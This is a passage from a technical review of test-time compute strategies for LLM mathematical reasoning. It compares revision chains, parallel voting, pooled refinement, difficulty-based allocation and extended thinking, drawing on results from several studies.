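- The success rate of a revision probably falls as a chain goes on, because the repairs that are easy for the model come early and a stuck chain repeats itself. This favours shorter chains.
- Problems in the same difficulty group have different values of h, so no single split suits all of them.
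- The calculation counts answers, and ignores waiting time and the cost of rereading.

Rance and colleagues, who found that over half of sequential runs soon got stuck, also compared the coverage of sequential methods with that of 60 parallel answers. With GPT OSS 120B alone, the sequential methods did not consistently cover more problems. They covered more in almost every case when each call went to one of three models at random, even though the parallel answers came from the same mixture of models. In the toy model's terms, switching models helps a chain change approach. But switching models also made the methods more likely to abandon correct answers, so the strongest model alone still gave better final accuracy than a fixed mixture.

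### Starting again when revision stops helping

The splits so far are fixed before the model writes anything. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, instead let each chain determine its own length. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes four independent answers.
2. It revises each answer with a fixed prompt, always choosing the most probable next token.
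3. If a revision reproduces the answer exactly, any further revision would do the same. The method keeps that answer as a vote and starts a new chain in its place.
4. When the budget runs out, the method takes a majority vote over the last complete answer of each chain.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 49% of first revisions changed nothing. At the largest budget, the method solved 84.6% of MATH-500, compared with 81.5% for a version that revised its four starting answers and then stopped. Revising those four answers added at most 2.5 points, while the new chains added 3.0 to 6.0 points, with larger gains at larger budgets. This agrees with the toy model's prediction that extra compute should go to more chains.

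However, at equal FLOPs, the adaptive method only matched a plain majority vote over independent answers on three of five mathematics benchmarks and lost to it on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. Because revisions used part of its budget, it collected only about a sixth as many votes. Across models and benchmarks, the method beat voting by 1.3 points on average when revisions corrected clearly more answers than they made wrong, and lost by 8.7 points when they made more answers wrong than they corrected.

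At equal FLOPs, the method needed 41% to 61% as many sequential steps as voting. But the comparison ran voting as four queues, each generating its answers one after another. Hardware that can generate more independent answers at once would shorten the wait much more for voting than for a chain.

Bilal and colleagues also tested sequential revision in the style of Snell and colleagues, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew. This is not a failed replication of the 2024 result, because their model was not trained to revise and their vote used only the last answer in each chain, so it could not recover a correct answer that a later revision had replaced.

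### Revising from a summary of several drafts

Separate chains share nothing until the final selection, so the right method in one chain cannot be combined with the right arithmetic in another. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Parallel-Distill-Refine (PDR). In one configuration, the model writes 16 drafts in parallel and condenses them into a short summary. It then writes eight new drafts from the problem and the summary, and repeats the process with four drafts and then one, which is the final answer. Each summary has a fixed maximum length and replaces the previous one, so the prompt does not grow from round to round. With one draft per round and no summary, the method becomes ordinary sequential refinement.

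Researchers tested PDR and sequential refinement on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, running each problem 16 times. With a total of 442,000 tokens per problem, PDR scored 90.6% and sequential refinement, which needed 17 rounds, scored 90.4%. The PDR score matches the 90.63% that they report elsewhere for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference is about one answer in 480, so the two methods were effectively equally accurate.

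The difference was in the sequential path, the tokens that must be generated one after another to produce the final answer. PDR's path was 172,000 tokens long and sequential refinement's was 442,000, or 2.57 times as long. The shorter path saves time only if the hardware can generate the drafts in parallel.

The better method for a given amount of total compute depends on the model. When Madaan and colleagues plotted accuracy against total tokens, sequential refinement did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while PDR did better with OpenAI's o3-mini. They suggest that Gemini is better at checking its own work. Consistent with this, when they allowed only wrong drafts into the next prompt, accuracy fell sharply for both models, but more for o3-mini.

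PDR has no separate verifier, but it still depends on good selection between rounds, when the model chooses what to carry forward. On AIME 2025, with the largest thinking budget, carrying forward a written summary of all the drafts gave 87.7% accuracy with Gemini and 83.5% with o3-mini, compared with 79.6% and 72.1% for two drafts chosen at random.

Four AIME 2024 problems that Gemini usually got wrong show where more drafts might help. Madaan and colleagues doubled the first round from 16 drafts to 32 and added a fifth round:

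| Problem | Correct drafts in the wider first round | Correct final answers, smaller run | Correct final answers, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 32 | 7 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 0 of 32 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 3 of 32 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The extra compute helped only when the first round produced a correct draft, and not always then. With 16 runs per problem, even the gain on the first problem could be due to chance.

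### Comparing pooled revision with a majority vote

The drafts a model reads before revising could also go straight to a vote, so a pooled method has to be more accurate than that vote. *Learning to Refine* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a method it calls parallel self-refinement, in which a model writes four answers, reads them together and submits a fifth. The paper defines the refinement gap as the accuracy of the fifth answer minus the accuracy of a majority vote over the first four.

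Refinement and voting both averaged 39.4% over five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training. The gap between the methods tended to be larger for models with 14 billion parameters or more, but the trend is uneven. On AIME 2024, the 14B model without further training scored 16.0% with refinement and 17.5% with voting, while the 32B model scored 22.3% and 19.2%.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B model on solutions written by a stronger model. The stronger model wrote half of them directly and the other half after reading four of the 7B model's attempts at the problem. They deliberately kept cases in which all four attempts were wrong. The trained model averaged 73.6% when it refined four answers and 70.5% with a vote over the same four.

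Five votes is the fairer comparison, because refinement also writes a fifth answer. Five votes scored 71.1%, 2.5 points below refinement. On AIME 2024, the refined answer averaged 8,878 tokens and a direct answer averaged 13,232, so voting generates slightly more text in this comparison. Refinement also has to read the four drafts, but it receives only their final write-ups, which total under 4,000 tokens.

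A smaller experiment shows that both kinds of training example contribute. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the 7B model on 20,000 examples each and tested them on AIME 2024:

| Training examples | Single answer | Refined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solutions only | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Refinement only | 26.4% | 45.0% |
| Half of each | 37.5% | 51.5% |

Training on refinement alone left the model with weaker drafts to work from, while training on direct solutions taught it less about using them.

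Refinement's advantage over voting comes mostly from problems where correct drafts are in the minority. When one of the four drafts was correct on AIME 2024, refinement reached the correct answer 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for voting. When none was correct, refinement still succeeded 5.9% of the time, while voting could not succeed at all. A fresh fifth attempt would also sometimes succeed, so the 5.9% is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the wrong drafts.

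### Repeated pooling and its successors

Later work on pooled revision often builds on *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025). Its method keeps a population of answers. In each round, the model writes a new population, basing each answer on a random group of answers from the previous population. Writing twelve answers per round for five rounds uses a budget of 60 answers.

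Random groups keep the answers from all depending on one summary, but they don't keep the population varied for long. Rance and colleagues found that between 60.7% and 88.7% of runs got stuck within the first four rounds, more than for most methods that revise one answer at a time. They suggest that a larger set of answers gives the method more chances to find something it will keep repeating.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) points to compounding errors as a related weakness. A poor answer that stays in the population influences everything generated after it, much as a bad pruning decision affects the rest of a beam search. A final vote over independent chains avoids this because a bad chain can affect the vote but not the other chains.

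*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one model end to end to generate solutions in parallel and then aggregate them. In earlier work with similar training, by Madaan and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% with PDR on AIME 2024 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 80.8% after further training that included a round of PDR.

*ODSA* (2026) replaces the fixed schedule, which gives every problem the same number of answers and rounds, with a controller, a separate language model that chooses each action based on the results so far. The controller can request a new independent answer in a direction it specifies, combine existing answers into a new one, or propose an answer as final, which triggers a critique. The split between new answers and further work on existing ones can therefore adapt to each problem, but the method needs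 compute to run the controller and relies on it to choose well.

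## Estimating difficulty and choosing a method for each problem

Search, revision and plain sampling each work best on different problems, so a system choosing among them needs to know how hard a problem is before solving it. In the 2024 experiments, measuring difficulty took a lot of compute, which was not counted in the budget. Later methods need much less compute to measure difficulty, but no study has yet compared search and revision under a single compute budget.

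### How the 2024 policy worked

Snell and colleagues built their compute-optimal policy in four steps:

1. Sample 2,048 answers to each of the 500 test problems and compute the share that are correct, which estimates pass@1.
2. Sort the problems by pass@1 into five equal groups of about 100.
3. Split each group in half. For each budget, find the setting that solves the most problems in one half.
4. Measure that setting's accuracy on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

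With only about 50 problems in each half, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so the third step will sometimes pick the wrong setting.

The first step uses the answer key, so Snell and colleagues call the result oracle difficulty. Because a deployed system has no answer key, they also estimated predicted difficulty by averaging the PRM's final-answer score over the same 2,048 samples and sorting the problems by that average.

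Equal-sized groups depend only on how the problems are ranked, so a PRM that scores every problem 0.2 too high still produces the right groups. Errors that vary between problems can change the ranking. If the PRM gives 0.9 to a common wrong answer on one hard problem, that problem goes into an easy group and gets the settings for easy problems. The same PRM then selects the answer, so the policy is most likely to misjudge the difficulty of problems where selection is also least reliable.

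Predicted and oracle difficulty gave similar trends for both search and revision in the published charts. But for search at large budgets, part of the benefit disappeared with predicted difficulty, while accuracy kept improving with oracle difficulty.

### What the fourfold savings count

With settings chosen by difficulty, search with 16 generations nearly matched best-of-N with 64, and revision with 64 generations beat parallel sampling with 256. These comparisons use the best points on the curves. Snell and colleagues report a more than fourfold improvement in efficiency in their abstract, but a two- to fourfold improvement in their discussion.

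Neither comparison includes the compute used to estimate difficulty. The estimate takes 2,048 samples, which is 32 times a budget of 64. If a system had to estimate difficulty for every new problem, the search policy would use 2,064 answers to nearly match a method that uses 64. The system could also rerank the 2,048 answers it had already generated for the estimate.

Building the policy takes compute only once, like training a verifier, but placing each new problem in a group takes compute every time. Snell and colleagues note that a system could reuse the samples from this step when solving the problem, and suggest training a model to predict difficulty from the question alone. They tested neither idea, so their result shows how much compute a system could save if it already knew the difficulty.

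### Equal groups or fixed thresholds

Liu and colleagues object to equal groups because problems in the same group can have very different success rates for different generators. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, solves 76.2% of MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time. These problems would fill the three easiest of five equal groups and most of the fourth, so the model would almost always solve even a "medium" problem.

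They set fixed thresholds at a pass@1 of 50% and 10% instead of dividing problems into equal groups. The labels easy, medium and hard then keep their meaning when the generator or the test set changes. A system can also label one problem at a time, whereas equal groups require a set of problems to sort or cut-offs stored from an earlier set.

Fixed thresholds can leave too few problems in a group to choose settings reliably, as happened with the medium and hard problems for the 72B model. They also need accurate scores. The PRM that rates every problem 0.2 too high doesn't change equal groups, but with fixed thresholds it would move a problem with a true pass@1 of 0.35 from medium to easy. Equal groups work well enough for one generator on a stable mix of problems, but fixed thresholds are better for a policy that must still work when the model changes, provided someone checks the verifier's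 scores against known answers.

### Cheaper estimates of difficulty

The standard error of a pass@1 estimate from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true pass@1. At p = 0.5, that is 0.01 with 2,048 samples and 0.18 with eight. The table shows how often eight samples, marked against an answer key, would put a problem in each of Liu and colleagues' groups.

| True pass@1 | Rated hard | Rated medium | Rated easy |
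|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (hard) | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| 0.25 (medium) | 10% | 79% | 11% |
| 0.45 (medium) | 1% | 47% | 52% |
| 0.60 (easy) | 0% | 17% | 83% |

Eight samples separate easy problems from hard ones but often misclassify problems near a threshold. These errors may be tolerable, because a problem with a pass@1 of 0.45 probably responds to each method much like one at 0.55.

The samples used to estimate difficulty can also count toward the final answer. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), every question first gets the same small number of answers. The method measures how much they disagree, allocates the rest of the budget accordingly, and includes the first answers in the final vote. The estimate therefore takes no extra generations, and it works with models available only through an API because it needs only the answers.

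Agreement among samples can make a problem look easy when the generator consistently gives the same wrong answer, and drawing more samples does not fix this. If a generator reaches the same wrong answer 80% of the time, at least seven of eight samples will agree on it in about half of all trials.

Other methods estimate difficulty before the model writes anything. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) learns to assign values to the model's internal states as the model writes an answer. It then estimates a new question's difficulty from the value of the initial state, which depends only on the question. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) feeds the activations of selected neurons into a linear classifier that outputs the probability that a problem is hard. Both methods need access to the model's internals.

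Answer length may also indicate difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on all the datasets it studied, models write more on problems they solve less often. But that correlation uses averages over many models and samples, so the length of one answer from one model is a much noisier guide.

### The missing head-to-head test

Even a perfect estimate of difficulty would not settle how to divide a budget between search and revision. Snell and colleagues tested the two methods with different generators and verifiers, and compared each with its own best-of-N baseline. The fourfold reductions in compute they report for each method therefore do not show which is better on a given problem, and multiplying them into a sixteenfold reduction would be a mistake.

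The experiments also never combined the methods, so they don't show whether a budget of 64 answers should go entirely to search, entirely to revision, or half to search and half to revising the results. A mixture might do better than either method alone, because revision could fix an arithmetic slip in an answer found by search. It might also do worse, because answers from one search often share an early step, and revising several of them would repeat any error in that step.

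A test could answer this by using the same generator, trained to revise, for every method, and the same verifier, trained on both the generator's first attempts and its revisions. The test would compare best-of-N, beam search, revision chains, and search followed by revision at equal compute, including verification, and report accuracy for each difficulty group.

It would also need a control for the prompt, since search and revision both change what the model reads. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a study of workflow planning, has a good one, which samples complete workflows independently with the same prompt, sampling settings and number of generations as a tree search. If the tree search still does better than this control, the advantage comes from the search and not from the wording of its prompt.

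Two studies test how to combine independent attempts with later ones that build on them. *DynScaling* (2025) spends half of each problem's budget on independent answers before a sequential stage, and uses no verifier. *ReAPO* (2026) compared k independent answers with k/2 pairs, in which the model could make a second attempt conditioned on the verifier's feedback. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AIME 2025, independent answers did slightly better at very small budgets. At large budgets, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent answers with about 1.7 times fewer responses. This result measures coverage, so it doesn't show whether a system could pick out the extra correct answers. Neither study includes step-level search.

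### Moving the budget between problems

A system with many problems to solve can also use fewer samples on some and more on others. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) treats this as a bandit problem, which involves repeatedly deciding which of several options to try next. In each round, the paper's basic algorithm generates and scores one answer to every open problem. A problem closes when its best score reaches a threshold, and the rounds continue until the budget runs out or every problem has closed. The algorithm needs no separate estimate of difficulty, because hard problems stay open longer and so receive more samples.

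If the threshold perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones, the compute needed to solve every problem grows with the sum of 1/p over the problems, where p is a problem's pass rate. If every problem gets the same number of samples, the compute grows with the number of problems times the largest 1/p. For 100 problems with pass rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, those totals are about 520 and 10,000 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

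The measured gains depend heavily on the metric. The table shows improvements over uniform sampling on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| Generator | Average budget | Metric | Gain | Compute uniform sampling needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | Accuracy, selected by a PRM | 2.5 | 1.82× |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | Accuracy, selected by a PRM | 1.4 | 2× |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | Coverage | 10.7 | 2× |
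| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | Coverage | 11.1 | 3.93× |

The 11.1-point improvement highlighted in the abstract is in coverage, and most of the benefit disappeared when a PRM had to choose the answer. The theory assumes that the verifier never passes a wrong answer, but a real verifier sometimes will, and the method then stops sampling answers to that problem and keeps the wrong one. On AIME 2025, Zuo and Zhu used agreement among answers instead of a PRM, and accuracy rose by 3.33 points, or one problem out of 30.

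Zuo and Zhu's algorithm also beat a two-stage baseline that uses part of the budget on a uniform pilot and divides the rest by estimated difficulty, even when the baseline had the best of three pilot sizes (25%, 50% or 75% of the budget). A fixed pilot wastes samples on easy problems that one sample would have solved, so a pilot should be small.

Harder problems benefit more from extra attempts, but only up to a point. If each answer has probability p of being correct, one more answer after the first k raises coverage by p(1 − p)^k on average. With k = 8, that is 0.2 percentage points at p = 0.5, 4.3 at p = 0.11 and 0.9 at p = 0.01. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) shows that when a system assigns all attempts in advance and can't check the results, the best allocation peaks at intermediate difficulty and gives the hardest problems nothing.

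When answers can be checked, solved problems need no more attempts, and their remaining compute can go to the others. But the next attempt at an unsolved problem still succeeds with probability p, so extra attempts help least on problems the model almost never solves. Zuo and Zhu limit the samples per problem for this reason. On a set of especially hard MATH problems, they got better results by favouring those with more varied answers. The model's answers to problems it could not solve in 500 attempts were often incomplete or badly formatted, which the method counted as lack of variety.

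### Adapting the method within a problem

Zuo and Zhu decide how many answers each problem gets and always generate them the same way. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, let the generator choose the method too. For each problem, the system runs ten iterations:

1. The model writes a plan and picks reasoning tools, such as self-reflection or a numerical check.
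2. It picks best-of-N, beam search or lookahead search, and a size for it.
3. It generates a solution this way, with a PRM scoring the steps.
4. After the tenth iteration, the system submits the solution with the highest average step score.

This comes closer than the 2024 study to putting search and revision under one controller. The reported gains are large:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
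|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 43.8% → 65.4% | 71.2% → 81.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% → 10.0% | 6.7% → 13.3% |
| AMO-Bench | 2.0% → 4.0% | 2.0% → 4.0% |

However, the starting figures are for a single answer. The AIME gains are two problems out of 30 for each model, and all the results come from single runs. Bilal and colleagues also tested a control that reranks ten direct answers with the same PRM, and report only limited gains from it. That control still uses less compute, because one adaptive iteration can include a whole beam search. Liu and colleagues reached 88.0% on MATH-500 with the same Qwen generator and PRM, using ordinary search and sampling. They allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024 and may have used a much larger budget, so the difference does not show that the controller hurts, only that reaching 81.4% is not evidence that one is needed.

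The ten iterations are independent, so later attempts don't use information from earlier failures, and even easy problems get all ten. Choosing among them by average step score is also questionable, because a solution with nine steps at 0.95 and one fatal step at 0.10 averages 0.865, which is higher than a correct solution whose steps all score 0.85. Gains were weaker on the hardest MATH level, where Bilal and colleagues consider the PRM less reliable.

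Their controller is the generator with instructions for choosing, but it was not trained to choose well. In *Experience-Guided Adaptation of Inference-Time Reasoning Strategies* (2025), writing code was the best of the compared strategies for sorting words and the worst for AIME problems, so the choice matters. But the most flexible strategy was not the most effective, and the paper warns that such strategies can pick the wrong behaviour and often use much more compute than the right simple strategy would.

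*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) adapts at a finer scale, deciding how many candidate steps to verify at each point in a solution. The generator writes each step in a structured form. Automatic checks that take little compute reject steps that use an undefined symbol or contradict a known constraint. A small learned model ranks the rest, and the verifier evaluates only the top few. The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B as the generator and 500 MATH problems.

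| Method | Verifier calls reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 42.4% |
| Majority vote over 64 | 64 | 44.6% |
| Beam search | 64 | 51.8% |
| Verifying every candidate step | 64 | 45.0% |
| Automatic checks only | 58 | 47.6% |
| Checks and ranking, fixed number verified | 54 | 51.8% |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The last four rows add the parts one at a time, and each part helped. The abstract reports a 44% saving, but going from 64 calls to 44.8 is a 30% saving. The table also lists 64 verifier calls for the majority vote, which uses no verifier, and 64 for beam search, which would need 640 to score 64 candidates at each of ten steps. The true saving would be far larger than reported if Qu's beam search worked like Snell and colleagues', but if it really made 64 calls, it was a much smaller search than its label suggests.

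The rule for how many steps to verify also appears to conflict with the explanation given for it. The formula gives a higher number when the candidates' scores are spread out, but the explanation is that extra checks help most when many candidates' scores are close together. The method may work for some other reason. Its gain of 3.4 points over beam search, or 17 problems, is a good reason to test selective verification but a weak basis for adopting this particular rule.

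Li and colleagues' tail-guided search adapts by choosing which 100-token opening of an answer to continue. It fits a normal curve to the top 10% of the scores from each opening's completions, then uses the curve to predict the best score that opening could lead to. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on AIME 2024 and a budget of 300, the method earned a total reward of 59.5 using three openings with 40 completions each, compared with 36.9 for best-of-N.

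These totals are sums of reward-model scores, not counts of problems solved. Some conflict. For example, the total for best-of-1,000 with Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 is 247.1 in one passage and 337.9 in another.

The method also needs a large budget. Under Li and colleagues' rule, a budget of 64 answers allows about two openings with 14 completions each. The top 10% of 14 scores is one or two numbers, far too few to fit a curve. At this budget, comparing openings by a PRM's score, as ordinary beam search does, makes more sense.

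### When to pay for a stronger model

All of these methods are limited by what the generator can produce. Snell and colleagues compared their policy with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. They matched total FLOPs, including pretraining, so the smaller model could multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where M is the ratio of model sizes and R is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. With M = 14, the three values of R that they tested allow about 258 times the compute (R = 0.16), 63 times (R = 0.79) and 16 times (R = 22). Extra test-time compute generally won on easy and medium problems and when R was small. The larger model generally won on hard problems and when R was large.

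Someone choosing between two existing models is closest to the last case, because the pretraining is already done. One answer from the larger model then takes about as much compute as 14 from the smaller one. The ratio of their prices can be very different, so it is better to use actual prices where they are known.

### A procedure for a budget of 64

The following procedure combines these results. No study has tested it as a whole, and its cut-offs are starting points to adjust.

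1. **Prepare once.** On a few hundred problems with known answers, test the verifier on finished and partial answers, and measure how often a revision fixes wrong answers and breaks correct ones. The evidence on verifiers and revision models supports doing this for each new pairing.
2. **Sample eight independent answers and score them.** Reusing them in the final choice has support from work on agreement-based allocation. The number eight is a judgement. It uses an eighth of the budget and leaves 56 answers.
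3. **Count the answers that agree and look at their scores.** Agreement tracks difficulty imperfectly, and the verifier can catch some confident mistakes. Requiring both signals before stopping is an inference.
4. **Choose from the table.**

| Pilot result | Use of the remaining budget | What rests on evidence | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or eight agree, with high scores | Stop | Stopping early saved compute for Zuo and Zhu | The cut-off of seven |
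| Four to six agree | Revise each pilot answer seven times (eight chains) | Trained revision did well on Snell and colleagues' easier problems | Using agreement to find those problems, and the number of chains |
| Two or three agree, and the verifier judges partial answers well | Beam search with 56 candidates, keeping 14 | Search helped on medium and harder problems in several studies | Preferring it to revision here |
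| Two or three agree, and the verifier judges only finished answers well | Sample 56 more answers and rerank | Bad step scores hurt search more than reranking | Skipping revision |
| No two agree, and all scores are low | Sample eight more, then use a stronger model if nothing changes | Extra compute helped little on the hardest problems | When to switch |

Cases that fit no row of the table, such as eight matching answers with low scores, should go to more sampling or a stronger model. In that example, revision would start from the same answer each time, and that answer may be wrong.

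Suppose the pilot on the algebra problem gives 14/3 four times, 5 three times and 8/3 once. The generator has a workable approach but makes mistakes carrying it out, so the second row applies. Each of the eight answers starts a chain of revisions, and a verifier trained on revised answers chooses among all 64 answers. If tests showed that the revision model turns too many correct answers into wrong ones, more sampling would be safer.

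In the third row, the eight pilot answers are better used to check the 56 search results than pooled with them in one vote. The search results may share an early mistake, and they would outnumber the pilot answers seven to one. Any search result that matches no pilot answer should be checked more strictly.

Eight wrong answers are not enough evidence to apply the last row, because pass@1 could still be as high as 31% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). After 16 wrong answers, that limit falls to 17%. If pass@1 is 1%, the remaining 48 answers would have only a 38% chance of including a correct one, and the verifier would still have to identify it. The same compute could generate about three answers from a model 14 times larger.

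The choice between the second and third rows has the least support, because nobody has run that comparison. It is worth running both methods on the same held-out problems during preparation and recording which does better for each pilot result. This replaces the table's guesses with measurements for the system in question. Snell and colleagues similarly chose settings for each difficulty group, but here the problems are grouped by pilot result, which a deployed system can observe.

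The whole procedure also has to outperform a simple method that uses the same average compute. If 40% of problems stop after eight answers and the rest use all 64, the average is about 42 answers per problem, so the baseline should be best-of-42 on every problem. The comparison should also count the compute used for any verification and stronger-model calls. If the procedure does not do better on held-out problems, best-of-42 is preferable because it is easier to run and has fewer ways to fail.

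## Applying the choice to reasoning models, code and agents

The procedure for 64 answers suits a generator that writes a short solution and stops. A reasoning model is trained, through reinforcement learning or on another reasoning model's output, to think at length before it answers. As it thinks, it tries approaches, checks results and corrects mistakes, so a single answer already resembles a revision chain. An external revision chain may therefore add less, and each answer uses far more of the budget.

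Sampling independent answers still helps a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model of that name, reports that majority voting raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 79.8% to 86.7%. Voting over 16 answers from GPT-4o, which doesn't think at length, brought minimal improvement, even though those answers together used more tokens than DeepSeek-R1 did.

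### Guided search over long reasoning

The main search experiments, from Snell and colleagues to Cinquin and colleagues, all used generators that write short solutions. When a PRM is trained on such solutions, the wrong steps in its training data mostly lead to wrong answers. In long reasoning, the model often corrects a wrong step soon after making it. A PRM that scores each step for validity would give the wrong step a low score, and beam search might drop that path just before the correction. Soft rollout labels avoid this in principle, but the rollouts would have to come from a reasoning model.

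Length is also a problem for search. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote an average of 2,657 thinking tokens per MATH-500 problem. At 50 tokens per step, that is about 53 steps instead of ten. If each selection again has a 97% chance of keeping a valid path, a valid path survives ten selections 74% of the time but 53 selections only 20% of the time. Without caching, the verifier would also process about 71,600 tokens per candidate, compared with 2,750 for a ten-step solution. Checking every 500 tokens would leave about five selections and a survival rate of 86%, so longer intervals between checks are a sensible starting point.

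*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tests guided search on models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. It compares the search with weighted majority voting at a budget of 256 answers, and also uses a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model to guide larger generators. The baselines, averaged over four high-school competitions, show how much a good verifier could add:

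| Generator | One answer correct | At least one of 256 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.4% | 63.9% |
| 7B | 38.2% | – |
| 14B | 49.8% | – |
| 32B | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 60.8% | – |

A perfect selector over 256 answers from the smallest model would beat a single answer from the full DeepSeek-R1. But these figures don't show whether step-level search comes closer to that limit than a vote does. Cinquin and colleagues found that search did not beat best-of-8 with a generator that was also strong at mathematics. For a reasoning model, voting or reranking finished answers is therefore the safer default until a test on that model shows search does better.

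### Longer thinking or more answers

A user can also spend the extra budget on making one answer longer. Ghosal and colleagues did this with three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. Whenever a model tried to end its thinking, they removed the closing marker and inserted the word "Wait", so the model had to continue. Accuracy first rose and then fell. These are the results for the 1.5B model:

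| Benchmark | Ordinary thinking | Moderate extension | Longest extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.2% at 385 tokens | 87.3% at 1,100 | 70.3% at 15,980 |
| MATH-500 | 83.2% at 2,657 tokens | about 84.7% at 4,983 | 78.3% at 16,109 |

They then used the same 16,000 tokens to generate independent answers and took a majority vote. On GSM8K, voting raised accuracy by 10.1 points over ordinary thinking, while extending a single answer lowered it by 11.8. The budget is enough for about 41 ordinary answers on GSM8K, so the comparison was between a large vote and one heavily extended answer. On MATH-500, it is enough for only about six.

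Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simple model. Suppose answers lie on a line, the model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation v, and the reward is a bell curve of width s whose peak is a distance d from the model's average answer. The expected reward is then

1/√(2π(s² + v²)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + v²)))

The expected reward is highest when s² + v² = d². With d = 2 and s = 1, it rises from 0.072 at v = 0.5 to 0.121 at v = 1.73, then falls back to 0.072 at v = 5. More varied answers help a model whose average answer is wrong, until they vary so much that few land near the peak. Consistent with this, the entropy (a measure of variety) of the final answers on MATH-500 rose from 0.02 to 3.0 as thinking grew longer.

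The explanation is plausible but not established, and the practical result doesn't depend on it. In mathematics a nearly correct answer gets no credit, and entropy could rise because forced continuation makes the model produce text unlike what it learned to write. Ghosal and colleagues also call the early gains an illusion, which goes too far, since a user who submits one answer per problem still gets more of them right.

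*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with different models and a gentler method. The researchers let each model finish its solution, removed the final answer, and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model rated more probable. They repeated this 40 times on 90 AIME problems. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ-32B and the 1.5B DeepSeek model. It rose at first and then fluctuated for the 14B and 32B DeepSeek models and for LIMO, another reasoning model.

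The revisions turned wrong answers into correct ones in fewer than 10% of cases. The 14B and 32B DeepSeek models kept their original wrong answer at least 70% of the time. QwQ kept its wrong answer only 32% of the time, but its revisions lost more correct answers than they gained. For the same number of generated tokens, independent answers gave higher coverage than revisions for both QwQ and the 32B DeepSeek model. Revision had an advantage at the smallest budgets, because a majority vote needs at least three answers to improve on one.

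Zeng and colleagues also found that correct solutions were shorter on average than wrong solutions to the same question. They used this in a vote that gives each distinct answer the score

number of solutions / log(average length)

Length matters little in this formula unless the vote is close. An answer backed by five solutions averaging 8,000 tokens still beats one backed by four averaging 4,000. With 16 solutions per AIME problem, the rule changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.2 points compared with an ordinary vote. It is more useful with two solutions, where it breaks ties in favour of the shorter one. This tie-breaking raised the 32B DeepSeek model from 59.8% to 62.2%, but lowered QwQ from 41.8% to 40.2%.

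Often the extra text contains no new attempt. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, added "Wait" twice to the 32B DeepSeek model's answers on AIME 2024. Accuracy stayed at 77.8%, and about 98% of the final answers did not change. Marjanović and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that DeepSeek-R1 tends to return to problem framings it has already explored, and that thinking past a certain length can lower its accuracy.

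### When sequential refinement wins

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared three, six and nine independent attempts with the same number of sequential ones, where each attempt builds on those before it. The tests covered five open models, two years of AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sequential refinement won in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. Averaging their results over the three budgets and both AIME years gives these leads:

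| Model | Lead on AIME, in points | Lead on GPQA-Diamond, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 30.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| Kimi-K2 Instruct | 11.7 | 1.6 |

The studies tested different things under the name of sequential scaling:

| Study | Models | How the sequence continues | Answer submitted | Length |
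|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Small reasoning models | "Wait" inside one line of thought | The last | Up to about 16,000 tokens in all |
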